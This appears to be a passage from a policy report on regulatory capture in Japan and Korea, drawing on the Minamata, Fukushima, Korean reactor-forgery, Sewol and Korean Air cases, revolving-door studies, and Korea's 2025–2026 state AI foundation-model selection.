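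In 1965 doctors found Minamata disease in Niigata, hundreds of kilometres from Minamata, downstream from a factory where another company, Showa Denko, used the same process as Chisso. Victims in Niigata sued in 1967. In September 1968, twelve years after the first report of the disease, the government officially named Chisso's mercury as the cause of the Minamata outbreak. Chisso had stopped making acetaldehyde with mercury four months earlier, so the finding no longer threatened production.

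A group of victims who had moved to the Osaka area sued the state in 1982, and in 2004 the Supreme Court ruled in their favour. The court judged the government by what it knew at the end of November 1959, not by the first reports of illness. By then the government knew of many patients and deaths. It could also have recognised with high probability that the poison was an organic mercury compound from Chisso's factory, and it could have measured mercury in the waste water. Two water pollution laws allowed it to designate the bay as a protected area and set a standard that permitted no detectable mercury. In December, the MITI minister could then have ordered Chisso to improve its treatment or stop using the equipment. The court held that the failure to act from January 1960 was illegal and had allowed the disease to spread. The Japan Times' *State to blame for Minamata disease* reported that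 the court awarded 71.5 million yen to 37 victims, which is about 1.9 million yen each.

The state's financial stake in Chisso grew after the disaster. From 1978 Kumamoto Prefecture issued bonds and lent the proceeds to Chisso so it could pay compensation, and the finance ministry bought many of the bonds. The state thus had a reason to keep the number of recognised victims down. *A Minamata Verdict and an Administrative Travesty* (Kamata 2004) quotes an Environment Agency official who warned a government council in 1991 that looser criteria would bring more claims and could bankrupt Chisso. The authorities had certified 2,265 of the more than 20,000 people who had applied for recognition. Kamata writes as a critic of the ministry, but the official's words show that the company's survival affected the agency's thinking on a medical question.

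The Minamata case is good evidence that a ministry that promotes an industry may be slow to restrain it. It is weaker evidence about single champions, because several firms made acetaldehyde the same way and MITI was protecting a whole branch of industry. A similar failure occurred in coal mining, which MITI also promoted. ELAW's *2001 (Ju) 1760* summarises another 2004 ruling, in which the Supreme Court held the state liable because the MITI minister had not used mine safety powers to protect miners from lung disease caused by dust.

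### What TEPCO and its regulator knew about tsunamis

Japanese officials described nuclear power as a national policy carried out by private companies. Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which owned the Fukushima Daiichi plant, had private shareholders but also a regional monopoly, and it charged government-approved prices that covered its costs. The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), MITI's successor, promoted nuclear power, and the main inspector, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), was part of the same ministry. A separate Nuclear Safety Commission wrote guidelines.

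On 11 March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant and cut off almost all its power. Three reactors overheated and their cores melted. Japan's parliament, the Diet, set up the first independent investigation commission in its history, NAIIC, with legal powers to request documents. The commission's staff interviewed more than 1,000 people. Its chairman, Kiyoshi Kurokawa, later summarised its case in *Examining Regulatory Capture* (Kurokawa and Ninomiya, 2018), which calls the accident man-made and says that the regulators had served the industry instead of the public.

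In 2002 a government earthquake committee estimated a 20 percent chance within 30 years of a large tsunami-producing earthquake somewhere along a stretch of sea floor that included the area off Fukushima. In 2006 the Nuclear Safety Commission revised its guidelines to cover tsunamis that were very unlikely but possible during a plant's lifetime, and NISA told utilities to check existing plants. According to NAIIC, TEPCO and the regulators knew from 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the plant's buildings could cut off all power. NISA also knew that TEPCO had taken no measures against this, but gave it no specific instructions.

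In spring 2008 a TEPCO subsidiary used the 2002 estimate to calculate that the water could rise to 15.7 metres. The main reactor buildings stood on ground 10 metres above the sea. TEPCO's civil engineers began to plan a seawall and a breakwater. On 31 July Sakae Muto, the deputy head of the nuclear division, decided instead to ask a professional society to study the estimate, and to keep the old assumptions until the study was finished. One of the engineers' managers thought Muto was "buying time".

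*TEPCO and its governance* (Okuyama, 2026) reconstructs these decisions from testimony and documents in later court cases. Masao Yoshida, who headed the department that oversaw the civil engineers, called himself almost an amateur in this field. His deputy admitted to prosecutors that the company had no particular scientific grounds for overruling the engineers. In 2009 the engineers proposed a team from several departments to work on tsunami defences. A manager replied that equipment makers could hardly design anything without a definite water level, which Muto's decision had left open. The engineers had so little access to senior managers that their group manager encouraged staff to take up smoking so they could talk to those managers in the smoking room.

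Cost probably mattered too. Engineers had told Muto that a breakwater would take about four years and cost tens of billions of yen. An earthquake in 2007 had already closed TEPCO's largest nuclear plant and pushed the company into its first annual loss in decades. A company with a soft budget constraint should worry less about such costs, but TEPCO behaved more like one that was short of money and expected its regulator to be patient.

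TEPCO was due to submit its final safety check in June 2009, but decided internally to postpone it to January 2016. Kurokawa and Ninomiya report that the regulator, NISA, tacitly accepted the delay. The law did not require old reactors to meet new standards, so NISA could ask for improvements but had difficulty insisting on them. NAIIC found that TEPCO opposed new rules through the utilities' trade association, partly because a rule requiring improvements might help people who were suing to close existing plants.

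TEPCO also withheld its most important number, the 15.7-metre calculation, from NISA until 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami. Earlier that month, the company had met officials revising the government's earthquake assessment. Their draft included a warning that huge tsunamis had struck this coast several times. TEPCO asked them to change wording that suggested such earthquakes had happened repeatedly, and by 8 March they had added a sentence saying the data were insufficient to tell. Okuyama objects mainly to the secrecy of the meeting. A company may have good scientific reasons to question a sentence, but in an open procedure other scientists could have responded.

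In its defence, TEPCO describes the 2008 figure as a trial calculation for reference and argues that the 2011 tsunami far exceeded any prediction. TEPCO is right about the tsunami's size, but most of the evidence of delay concerns a smaller tsunami that its own engineers had already taken seriously.

### The missing rule on long power failures

A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, so its cooling must continue. If both the grid and the backup generators fail, which engineers call a station blackout, operators have only batteries and a few systems that work without mains power. The Atomic Energy Society of Japan's review of the Fukushima accident describes a rule on such blackouts that the United States adopted in 1988. Under Japan's guidelines, utilities did not need to consider a long blackout, on the assumption that someone would soon repair the power lines or start a generator.

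In the early 1990s, the Nuclear Safety Commission reconsidered whether to adopt a stricter rule on prolonged blackouts. NAIIC found that the commission asked the utilities themselves to write the explanation of why the rule was unnecessary. This is some of NAIIC's strongest evidence, because the decision favoured the companies that were asked to justify it. TEPCO's emergency manual accordingly had no instructions for a prolonged blackout.

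The guideline also discouraged TEPCO from thinking about the danger for itself. Yotaro Hatamura, who led a separate government inquiry, said in a PBS interview (*Yotaro Hatamura*) that once the government decided a complete loss of power needed no attention, nobody at TEPCO seemed to consider it further. Weak rules can therefore do more harm than no rules if a company treats compliance as proof of safety.

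NAIIC's evidence of capture is stronger than most because it documents what the companies wanted, how they lobbied and what the regulators then did. But NISA was probably also lenient because its parent ministry wanted nuclear power to expand, so it might have accepted many of the same delays without any lobbying. The commission's evidence does not show how much each cause contributed.

### Why the courts disagreed about Fukushima

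Residents who had to leave their homes sued the state for failing to use its powers over TEPCO. In June 2022 the Supreme Court of Japan (2022) rejected their claim. The majority considered what would have happened if the minister had ordered TEPCO to prepare for the tsunami the company had calculated in 2008, but did not decide whether METI had been negligent.

The majority concluded that TEPCO would probably have built a seawall for the calculated tsunami, and that the wall would probably not have kept out the real one. The calculated tsunami would have flooded the area around the buildings to a depth of about 2.6 metres, mostly from the southeast. The real one flooded it to as much as 5.5 metres and also came from the east. The majority did not think regulators would have required waterproof buildings as well, because Japanese practice before the accident relied on keeping the whole site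 dry.

The ruling is therefore weak evidence that oversight was adequate. Justices Kanno and Kusano both agreed with the outcome. Kanno thought that TEPCO and the state had both been too slow. Kusano examined the plant's electrical layout and found that outside power would probably have survived the smaller tsunami at most of the reactors. Justice Miura dissented, arguing that the state could have averted the accident by ordering measures such as a seawall and waterproofing (Stars and Stripes, 2022).

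The Tokai 2 plant, further south, gives some support to Miura's view. Before 2011, its operator, Japan Atomic Power, raised the walls around the seawater pumps and fitted some buildings with waterproof doors, though the work on the walls was unfinished when the tsunami came. The plant lost one of its three emergency generators, but the other two kept it cool. This shows that a Japanese utility could think of waterproofing before the accident. It doesn't prove that the same measures would have saved TEPCO's reactors, because the waves at Tokai were much lower than at Fukushima.

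TEPCO's shareholders separately sued its former managers, and in July 2022 a Tokyo court ordered four of them to pay the company 13 trillion yen, or $94 billion (Yamaguchi, 2022, *Japan court holds utility execs liable for Fukushima crisis*). The judges thought the managers could have prevented the disaster if they had taken the science more seriously. A higher court overturned the order in 2025 because it did not think the managers could have foreseen such a tsunami with enough certainty. Earlier that year the Supreme Court had upheld the acquittals of two of the four on criminal charges.

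Most of the money for victims came through the state. It took a majority of TEPCO's shares in 2012, and by 2022 it had given the company about 10 trillion yen in financial assistance. This shows that a government may have to keep a company in business after a disaster because nobody else can pay the victims or clean up the site. It is not evidence that TEPCO expected a rescue before the accident.

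### Forged certificates in Korean reactors

Korea's reactors belonged to Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power (KHNP), a subsidiary of the state-controlled Korea Electric Power Corporation (KEPCO). The government also wanted to export reactors, and in 2009 a group led by KEPCO won a contract worth about $20 billion to build four in the United Arab Emirates.

In November 2012 the economy ministry announced that eight suppliers had forged 60 quality certificates. An informant had exposed the forgeries. The certificates covered 7,682 parts, such as fuses, switches and cooling fans, delivered over the previous decade. KHNP had installed more than 5,000 of the parts in five reactors, mainly Units 5 and 6 at Yonggwang in the southwest. The government shut both units while KHNP replaced them.

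A more serious case followed in May 2013, also after a tip. It concerned control cables, which must keep working in the heat, steam and radiation of an accident so operators can still send signals to safety equipment. The manufacturer, JS Cable, had hired a testing firm called Saehan TEP. When samples failed part of the test, Saehan changed the results. Another KEPCO subsidiary, KEPCO Engineering & Construction, was supposed to review the test reports for KHNP, but prosecutors found that its staff had helped arrange the deception.

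The testing system had several conflicts of interest, and the three organisations that could approve a cable had little to gain by rejecting it. The supplier chose and paid the tester, so a strict tester risked losing customers. The reviewer belonged to the same state group as the buyer, which needed its new reactors on time. KEPCO's president chaired the association that accredited Saehan. Retired employees of the nuclear companies also took jobs with suppliers, much as Japanese officials did under *amakudari*.

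The government then checked old certificates across the industry. By October 2013 it had found 277 forgeries among about 22,000 test documents for 20 operating reactors, and 2,010 among about 218,000 for eight reactors that were shut down or under construction. Prosecutors had charged 100 people by then. A court later jailed a former head of KHNP for taking bribes from a supplier.

The forgeries had gone undetected for years, which supports the prediction that a state inspects its champions too little. But the state's response counts against the prediction that it also punishes them lightly. The regulator, the Nuclear Safety and Security Commission, which Korea had separated from the promotion of nuclear power in 2011, ordered two running reactors shut down and kept two others from starting. Ten of the country's 23 reactors were then out of service just before the summer peak in electricity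 demand, and the government had to ask offices and factories to save power. Later that year, cables at Shin Kori 3 failed a new test. That reactor was the model for the ones Korea was building in the Emirates, and KEPCO faced penalties if Shin Kori 3 opened late. KHNP replaced the cables anyway, which delayed the reactor.

However, an independent regulator can only act on problems it knows about. In February 2012, the Kori 1 reactor lost all power for 12 minutes during maintenance after a backup generator failed to start. Managers hid the blackout for a month, although government inspectors worked at the site. It became public after a Busan city councillor heard people discussing it in a restaurant. The blackout happened less than a year after the Fukushima accident, at a time when nuclear regulators worldwide were concerned about power failures.

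### The *Sewol*

The *Sewol* capsized off Korea's southwest coast on 16 April 2014, and 304 people died, most of them pupils from one school. The ship's owner, Chonghaejin Marine, was a medium-sized ferry company. The state-owned Korea Development Bank had lent it about 10 billion won to buy the ship, but this was an ordinary ship loan, and no ministry was trying to turn the company into an international competitor.

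Chonghaejin had bought the ferry second-hand from Japan in 2012, after the Korean government relaxed the age limit for passenger ships. The company added cabins at the stern, which made the ship top-heavy. The Korean Register of Shipping, a private body that inspected ships on the state's behalf, approved the changes on condition that the ferry carry no more than 987 tonnes of cargo and take on much more ballast water. On its last voyage, it carried over 2,100 tonnes of cargo and too little ballast.

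The Korea Shipping Association was supposed to check the ferry Sewol's load before each departure. Its members were shipping companies, including those it inspected, and ten of its twelve heads had been senior ministry officials. The Associated Press found in 2014 that the ferry had exceeded its cargo limit on 246 trips in 13 months. Separate bodies recorded the limit and the cargo, and nobody compared the two. Korea's Board of Audit and Inspection also found that port officials had approved the ferry's route based on altered documents.

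The pattern is much the same as in the nuclear industry. Inspectors depended on the companies they inspected, and retired officials held posts in the industry. Delegating inspection to an industry body was enough to produce this pattern. Directed finance cannot explain it, because the government had no large investment in Chonghaejin to protect and no national plan that depended on it. A government that wants a favoured lab to be safe would therefore have to avoid delegating inspection to an industry body, even if it never bought shares in the lab.

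Investigators agreed more readily about the overloading than about why the ship turned so sharply. A commission that examined the raised hull published two competing explanations in 2018. Half its members thought faults in the ship could account for the sinking, while the other half wanted to leave open the possibility of an outside force.

### The same failures without a champion

Some of the closest comparisons come from the United States, where most nuclear operators are private and the regulator has been separate from the government's promotion of nuclear power since 1975. In 2001 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission suspected that the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio had dangerous cracks. Its staff drafted an order to shut the plant for inspection by the end of the year. The owner, FirstEnergy, objected, and the commission let the plant run until the following February. Workers then found that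 acid had eaten a large hole in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a steel lining less than a centimetre thick to hold back the pressure.

The commission's inspector general concluded in 2002 that the commission had allowed the delay largely to limit the owner's financial losses, and had in effect demanded absolute proof of danger before it would shut a plant. The commission's chairman disputed this. If the inspector general was right, an independent regulator with no stake in the company made a mistake similar to MITI's at Minamata. The comparison is imperfect because the US government subsidised nuclear power in its early decades and still limits operators' liability, but FirstEnergy was never a national champion.

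Comparisons within Japan also suggest that a company's own choices matter. Tohoku Electric's Onagawa plant was closer to the centre of the 2011 earthquake than Fukushima Daiichi, and a tsunami of about 13 metres struck it. But the company had built the plant nearly 15 metres above the sea, largely because a former executive had insisted on high ground. Tohoku Electric and TEPCO had the same ministry and inspectors and similar price regulation, but weak oversight left each company to decide how high to build, and not all of them chose badly.

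Inquiries seldom examine plants like Onagawa as closely as those that failed. They can also miss important facts about the failures they investigate. *Lessons From Fukushima* compares the findings of four major investigations into the Fukushima disaster, but the details of how TEPCO's managers overruled the civil engineers became public only in court between 2017 and 2019. The National Institute for Minamata Disease (1999) set up its study group on the history of that disaster in 1997, 41 years after the first official report, when some of the people who made the decisions had already died.

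The American and Korean nuclear figures are hard to compare because the American one counts plants and the Korean one counts documents. In 1990 the US General Accounting Office reported that 72 of the country's 113 nuclear plants (64 percent) had received, or probably received, substandard or counterfeit parts. The Korean government found forgeries in only about 1 percent of its documents, but those 277 forgeries come to about 14 for each of the 20 operating reactors, so every reactor would have been affected if they were spread evenly. To learn whether state-backed companies cheat more, auditors would have to randomly sample the same kind of document from state-backed and other companies before anything had gone wrong.

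## Studies of regulators' independence and of reforms

Researchers have also looked at large numbers of ordinary firms for the pattern that the accident inquiries described. Many of their studies use *amakudari*, because the jobs that retired officials take can be traced publicly.

### Retired officials on the boards of banks

In *Did Amakudari Undermine the Effectiveness of Regulator Monitoring in Japan?* (2001), Akiyoshi Horiuchi and Katsutoshi Shimizu compared Japanese regional banks with and without retired finance officials on their boards in the years before the property bubble burst. Banks with retired officials tended to hold less capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors suffer, and to end up with more loans that borrowers had stopped repaying. Fewer officials moved to banks during the 1990s, but the gap between the two groups of banks grew wider.

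But a weak bank has more reason to hire an official, and a worried ministry has more reason to send one. Van Rixtel and Hassink (2002), in *Monitoring the Monitors*, tried to distinguish between three explanations: the jobs were only a reward for officials, the ministry was sending people to watch over troubled banks, or troubled banks were buying influence. If the jobs were only a reward, hiring would be unrelated to the bank's performance. Under the other two explanations, hiring should follow a fall in profits. The bank should then lend more cautiously if the ministry sent the official to watch over it, but take more risks if it hired the official for influence.

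Hiring did follow falling profits, so the rival explanation is partly right. But lending to risky industries rose afterwards, which doesn't fit well with the idea that the officials were there as monitors. Profits also rose, and defenders of the practice might credit the officials, but we would also expect a few good years from a bank that was gambling, because risky loans pay high interest until the borrowers default.

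These studies infer lax supervision from banks' behaviour. Rhee and Hwang, in *Effects of Revolving Doors in the Financial Sector*, looked at penalties directly. Shortly after a Korean financial firm hired a former official of the Financial Supervisory Service, the country's main financial supervisor, its probability of being penalised fell by 16.4 percent. Hiring from other public bodies made no significant difference. The firms' risk management did not improve, so better behaviour does not obviously explain the fewer penalties.

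American financial firms with former officials as executives became sounder, and their chance of a penalty hardly changed. Rhee and Hwang connect the contrast with Korea to the number of supervisors. Several agencies supervise financial firms in the United States, while one agency does most of this work in Korea, so a friend in that agency is more useful. This is only a plausible guess, because the two countries differ in many other ways. Other American research suggests that officials who hope for industry jobs sometimes enforce rules more strictly, to show future employers how competent they are.

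### Officials who know how the state lends

State-directed finance gives firms a further reason to hire officials. For *How firms, bureaucrats, and ministries benefit from the revolving door*, Incerti (2025) collected data on the first jobs that Japanese civil servants reported after leaving government between 2009 and 2019. About 6,100 officials went to companies and 6,300 to non-profit or public bodies. Incerti matched companies that hired an official with similar companies that did not, and followed both groups' borrowing from the government.

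Two to three years after hiring a former official, companies held about 3 billion yen more in government loans than the companies they were matched with. The difference had disappeared by the fifth year. It came entirely from hires who had worked at the finance ministry or METI, the industry ministry that picked Noetra. Loans from private lenders did not rise, which counts against the possibility that the hiring companies had simply become better borrowers. The hiring companies were larger than others but earned less than half the return on investment.

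Although the dataset is large, the result depends on how the companies were matched. When Incerti required the matched companies to resemble each other for two years before the hire instead of one, the overall effect was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. For METI and finance ministry hires, the increase in the year of the hire remained statistically distinguishable from zero.

Japan had tried to restrict the practice just before these data begin. A 2008 reform banned ministries from arranging jobs for their staff, made officials report new posts and set up a commission to monitor compliance. Officials also had to wait two years before joining an organisation they had directly overseen. The data come from the reporting rule, so a full comparison with earlier years isn't possible, but firms evidently still benefited from hiring economic ministry officials after the reform.

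One possible reason is that the rules target individuals. Asai, Kawai and Nakabayashi (2021), in *Regulatory capture in public procurement*, found that Japanese firms won more government contracts in a pattern consistent with an exchange for jobs for retired officials, and that the ministries were involved as organisations. If a ministry rewards companies that hire its retired staff, no single official needs to have done the employer a favour. Such exchanges are also difficult to prove. Cho, in *Jobs in the bureaucratic afterlife*, treats jobs for former Korean regulators as deferred payment for corrupt favours, but offers only tentative evidence.

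Electricity companies' hiring of retired officials also explains less about nuclear safety than critics often suggest. After the Fukushima accident, The Japan Times (2011) reported that 68 former METI officials had taken top posts at 12 electricity suppliers over 50 years. Five went to TEPCO, slightly below the average of 5.7 per company. The retired officials may help explain why METI was lenient towards the whole industry, but they cannot explain why TEPCO prepared worse for a tsunami than Tohoku Electric did.

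### Korean courts and chaebol executives

Korean courts have often spared the heads of large business groups (chaebol) from prison. *What Constitutes “Too Big to Jail?”* (Choi, Kang and Lee, 2018) examined the sentences of 252 people convicted of corporate crimes, mostly of using one company's money to benefit its owners or another company in the group. Defendants connected to a chaebol were 9.9 percent less likely to go to prison than the others, and those who did go received terms 19 months shorter. The difference remained after allowing for the quality of the defence lawyers.

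*Too Big to Jail?* (이, 2016) used a smaller sample of managers of listed companies who were accused of embezzlement or breach of duty between 2004 and 2008. According to ProMarket's account, none of the 28 managers from large groups went to prison, but 19 of the 50 from other firms did. If the courts had ignored group membership, a split that extreme would have occurred by chance about once in 22,000 times. Differences between the crimes may justify some of the gap, and the larger sample suggests a much smaller gap.

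Choi, Kang and Lee offer two explanations. Judges may fear that jailing the head of a very large group would damage the economy, just as governments fear letting a large bank fail. The gap was 11.2 percent for the ten largest groups and 8.7 percent for smaller chaebol, which weakly supports this explanation. Judges also often accepted the defence that an executive had broken the law to help the group and gained nothing personally. This second explanation is more troubling for safety, because a manager who hides a failed test to protect a launch date could offer the same defence.

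Even so, these studies are only indirect evidence about safety inspection. The punishment a manager expects is roughly the chance of getting caught multiplied by the likely sentence. The court studies measure sentences, while inspectors mainly affect the chance of getting caught, and inspectors and judges work for different bodies and have different careers. The victims in the court cases were also mostly shareholders, and a judge who is lenient about money moved between two subsidiaries may be much harsher when people have died. Korean prosecutors, for example, charged many people over the forged reactor certificates.

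The studies compare large groups with small firms, so they cannot separate the effect of state support from the effect of size. A chaebol that had never received a cheap loan might have been given the same treatment.

### Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority

Reforms make it possible to compare the same industry under different regulators, which the inquiries could not do. Before the Fukushima accident, officials moved repeatedly over their careers between METI's nuclear inspectorate and the divisions that promoted nuclear power, according to a New York Times report quoted by the Institute for Policy Studies. In September 2012 Japan replaced the inspectorate with the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), attached to the environment ministry and run by five commissioners whom parliament must approve. The law also placed restrictions on senior staff returning to ministries that promote nuclear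 power.

Unlike its predecessor, the NRA had the power from parliament to hold old reactors to new standards and to refuse to let a plant run until its owner had made the improvements. By the end of 2024, only 14 of the 54 reactors that Japan had before the accident had restarted. The NRA's strictness explains only part of this, because owners scrapped many of the others, and courts and local governments delayed some.

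Individual decisions are better evidence. In November 2024 the NRA ruled that the Tsuruga 2 reactor could not restart, the first refusal under the new standards. The standards forbid reactor buildings above an active fault, and expert panels had concluded in 2013 and 2015 that one ran beneath the plant (World Nuclear News, *Tsuruga 2 non-compliant with safety standards, regulator rules*, 2024). The owner disputed the finding for years. But the reactor had stood idle since 2011, so the refusal hurt the government much less than closing a working plant would have.

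The NRA has also stopped plants from operating. In 2019 it refused to give Kyushu Electric more time to build backup control facilities against terrorist attacks, and the company had to shut down both reactors at its Sendai plant the following year. In April 2021 the NRA barred TEPCO from operating its Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant because of serious security failures, such as broken intruder detectors. The ban lasted until December 2023, even though the state, TEPCO's majority owner, needed the plant's earnings to help pay for the Fukushima accident. This is some of the clearest evidence against the prediction that a government will always be lenient with a company it has a large stake in. The power to withhold permission seems to have mattered as much as the move out of METI, because the NRA could act without persuading TEPCO.

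A regulator's independence and legal power don't help if it cannot tell that a company is lying. Chubu Electric wanted to restart two reactors at Hamaoka, on a coast where seismologists expect a very large earthquake, so it had to estimate the strongest shaking the plant might face. It told the NRA that it had calculated 20 possible earthquake waves and chosen the one closest to their average. Xinhua's *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026) explains that employees actually picked the wave they wanted and then selected 19 others that made it look average.

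An invented example shows why this is hard to detect. Suppose calculations done honestly give shaking between 900 and 1,500 units, with an average of 1,200. An engineer who wants 1,000 takes a wave of that strength, reruns the calculation many times, and keeps 19 results that average about 1,000. A reviewer who checks the 20 waves will find no arithmetic errors. To detect the selection, the reviewer would have to see the discarded results or run the calculations independently.

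The NRA reviewed the application for nine years and accepted the company's figure as reasonable in September 2023, according to Xinhua's *报告证实日本核电站地震评估造假* (2026). An outside tip, not the review, exposed the manipulation. In September 2026 a committee of outside lawyers found improper practices in at least 208 of 225 suspect assessments and lacked the records to judge the other 17. Staff had felt pressure from senior managers to manipulate the data, according to World Nuclear News' *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (2026). The company withdrew its application, and its president and chairman resigned. By December the NRA's staff had reportedly placed the case in the most serious of four grades, and a penalty was expected before the end of the year, according to Xinhua's *日本一核电站抗震数据造假被定为“最严重”级别* (2026).

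At Hamaoka, the new regulator missed the fraud, much as its predecessor had missed TEPCO's tsunami calculation, but it treated the company far more severely once it knew. The reactors never restarted on the false figures, partly because the rules required approval before a restart.

A regulator can also lose its independence gradually. The Citizens' Nuclear Information Center, which campaigns against nuclear power, objects in *The Nuclear Regulation Authority should implement strict regulations to ensure its independence* (2026) that the NRA borrows staff from the companies it regulates and their subcontractors, and places some of them in its licensing departments. The center acknowledges that such staff are a fairly small share of the NRA's 1,064 employees and may not work on matters involving their own employer. A regulator that never hired from the industry would find it harder to understand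 the plants, so the NRA may need to borrow some staff.

A 2023 legal change may matter more. Parliament moved the limit on how long reactors may operate from the law that the NRA enforces to one that METI administers. The NRA still checks the condition of old reactors. Its commissioners accepted the change four to one. The dissenter, the geologist Akira Ishiwatari, objected that no new scientific finding justified it and that it did not make reactors safer.

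### Korea's nuclear regulator

Korea's science ministry both licensed reactors and sponsored nuclear research until October 2011, when the country created the Nuclear Safety and Security Commission. The new commission reported to the president, and its head had the rank of minister. In March 2013 a new government placed the commission under the prime minister and lowered its head to the rank of vice minister.

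The commission ordered the shutdowns over forged cable tests only two months after it lost rank, which suggests that rank alone does not determine how strict a regulator is. It still had the authority to stop a reactor, and a separate technical institute could still judge whether the cables were safe. One episode cannot show that rank is unimportant, since the forgeries were a public scandal and leniency would have been politically dangerous.

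Physical inspection has uncovered other problems. After corrosion turned up in the steel lining of one reactor building in 2016, the commission had other reactors checked. At Hanbit 4, in the southwest, workers found more than a hundred voids in the concrete of the containment building, which is meant to hold in radiation after an accident. One was about a metre and a half deep. Builders had left the voids in the 1990s, and two decades of paperwork had not revealed them. The reactor stayed closed from 2017 until late 2022.

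Courts have also had to correct the commission. In 2015 it allowed Wolsong 1, one of the country's oldest reactors, to run for another ten years. Local residents sued, and in 2017 a Seoul court annulled the decision. The court found that two commissioners should not have taken part because they had recently done work connected with the operator, and that the commission had not properly compared the reactor with current safety standards. A commission separate from the promoting ministry may still have members close to the industry. Residents could challenge this decision because the law let them sue.

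### Korean Air and pressure from abroad

The modern Korean Air began as a national champion in 1969, when Park Chung-hee's government persuaded the Hanjin group to take over the loss-making state airline. The airline had no domestic rival until 1988, and it had a poor safety record. In August 1997 one of its jets hit a hill while approaching Guam, killing 228 people. The US National Transportation Safety Board blamed the crew and the airline's training, and found that Korea's aviation authority had supervised the airline ineffectively. It also criticised the US aviation authority for restricting a warning system at Guam that might have alerted controllers.

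The main change at Korean Air followed two crashes and outside pressure, and Korea's own regulator did not bring it about. In April 1999 a Korean Air cargo plane crashed in Shanghai. Delta Air Lines stopped selling seats on Korean Air flights, and the US Defense Department told its staff not to fly with the airline. President Kim Dae-jung publicly criticised the founding family's management, and the founder stepped down as chairman, though his son took over. After another cargo crash, near London in December 1999, the airline hired a former Delta executive to run its flight operations and rebuilt its pilot training with foreign help.

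In August 2001 the US Federal Aviation Administration lowered Korea's safety rating, which measures whether a country's inspectors meet international standards, not whether its airlines are safe. Korean airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but could not add new ones, and their American partners could no longer sell seats on Korean flights under their own flight numbers. The Korean government dismissed its transport minister, revised the aviation law and hired more inspectors. Korea regained the top rating in December.

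That speed shows how much the sanction hurt. But a country cannot train experienced inspectors in four months, so the rating is better evidence that Korea had created the necessary laws and posts than that its inspections had become good. In 2008 a United Nations audit gave Korea one of the highest scores in the world for aviation oversight, which suggests that the improvement lasted.

Korean Air had no fatal accidents from 2000 through 2024. It had five in the previous 20 years, not counting a plane that Soviet forces shot down and another that North Korean agents bombed. At that rate, the probability of 25 years without one would be about 0.2 percent. Flying became safer everywhere in this period, but even if the airline's accident rate would have halved anyway, the probability would be only about 4 percent, so its own reforms probably made a difference. Partners and customers seem to deserve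 more of the credit than the rating, because the last fatal crash came 20 months before the downgrade.

Foreign pressure worked because Korean Air could not replace the American market, and because Delta and the Defense Department had their own passengers and staff to protect. Delta and the Department had less reason to examine Korea's smaller airports. In December 2024 a Jeju Air jet landed without its wheels down at Muan, in the southwest, overran the runway and hit a concrete-reinforced mound that held navigation equipment. The crash killed 179 people. The transport ministry was responsible for both building airports and regulating their safety, and the board that began investigating the crash was part of the ministry.

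## State-backed AI developers in Korea and Japan, 2025 to 2026

Korea first split its support for AI models among five teams, while Japan chose one company. By December 2026 Korea was also preparing to put most of its money into a single project. Neither programme has produced a frontier model, so the evidence so far is about how officials chose the firms, what conditions they set and how much they disclosed.

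### Korea's tournament

Korea's science ministry launched a project in June 2025 to develop foundation models, which are large AI models that companies can adapt to many uses. In August the ministry chose five teams, led by LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Naver Cloud, NC AI and the start-up Upstage. It planned to supply them with chips and data, drop the weaker teams in stages, and support the last two until the end of 2027.

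The Korean teams' target was at least 95 percent of the performance of leading models from the previous six months, according to *정부, 4.7조 '프론티어 AI' 12월 공모…내년 2월 출자 대상 뽑는다* (이, 2026). Unlike the fixed annual sales targets of Korean exporters in the 1970s, this target rises whenever an American or Chinese lab releases a better model, so a team can improve quickly and still fall further behind.

The ministry eliminated NC AI and Naver Cloud in its first cut in January 2026. LG's team came first with 90.2 points out of 100, against an average of 79.7, according to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race*. Naver Cloud, which belongs to the company behind Korea's leading search engine, had used open-source components to process video and audio. No licence restricted their use, but the ministry disqualified Naver Cloud for breaking its rule that teams must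 train their models from newly set weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Naver accepted the decision and declined to reapply.

The case shows that the Korean government can still withdraw support from a large company. But the government lost little by doing so, because three other teams had passed. Withdrawing is much harder for the bank in Dewatripont and Maskin's model, which has already paid for half of its only project.

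The ministry had wanted four teams in the second round, so it held an extra selection, which the start-up Motif Technologies won. In August 2026 Motif was the next to go. Lee (2026), in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*, gives the weights and margins:

| Part of the evaluation | Points available | Average of four teams | Gap between best and worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks (standard tests) | 40 | 22.5 | 4.0 |
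| Expert reviews | 35 | 28.8 | 2.4 |
| User ratings | 25 | 17.6 | 5.0 |

Motif's model scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an outside test that combines many benchmarks. This was the best result of the four. The ministry said it was also the tenth-best score in the world and the best from any country except the United States and China. But Motif did worse than the others on usability.

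User ratings carried the fewest points but decided the result, according to mt.co.kr's *National Representative AI Second Selection* (2026). A panel of 49 AI professionals awarded 15 of the 25 user-rating points, and about 184 members of the public awarded the other 10. A team that led a rival by 4 points on benchmarks but trailed it by 5 on user ratings would be a point behind before the expert scores were added. The ministry did not publish each team's total, so outsiders cannot tell exactly how close the decision was. Its vice minister, Ryu Je-myung, said only that the differences were slight.

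In the 1970s, foreign customers rather than officials decided whether a Korean exporter had done well. The outside index is the closest equivalent here, and the team that did best on it lost. This doesn't prove favouritism, because developers can tune a model to do well on benchmarks, and a high score doesn't show that a hospital or a factory could use it. But the ministry praised SK Telecom for large commercial deployments and Upstage for its links with the web portal Daum. A start-up has few customers, so judging usability partly favours firms that were already large and well connected when they entered.

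The firms also have some say in how the ministry will judge them because, as 안 reported, it has been discussing the criteria for the third round with the three remaining teams. The teams know enough to help design a fair test, but they could also push for criteria that favour their own models. Each team received about 1,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips for the second half of 2026, up from about 768 in the first half. The third round runs until the end of January 2027, and the ministry plans to name the two finalists in mid-February.

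### The turn towards a single project

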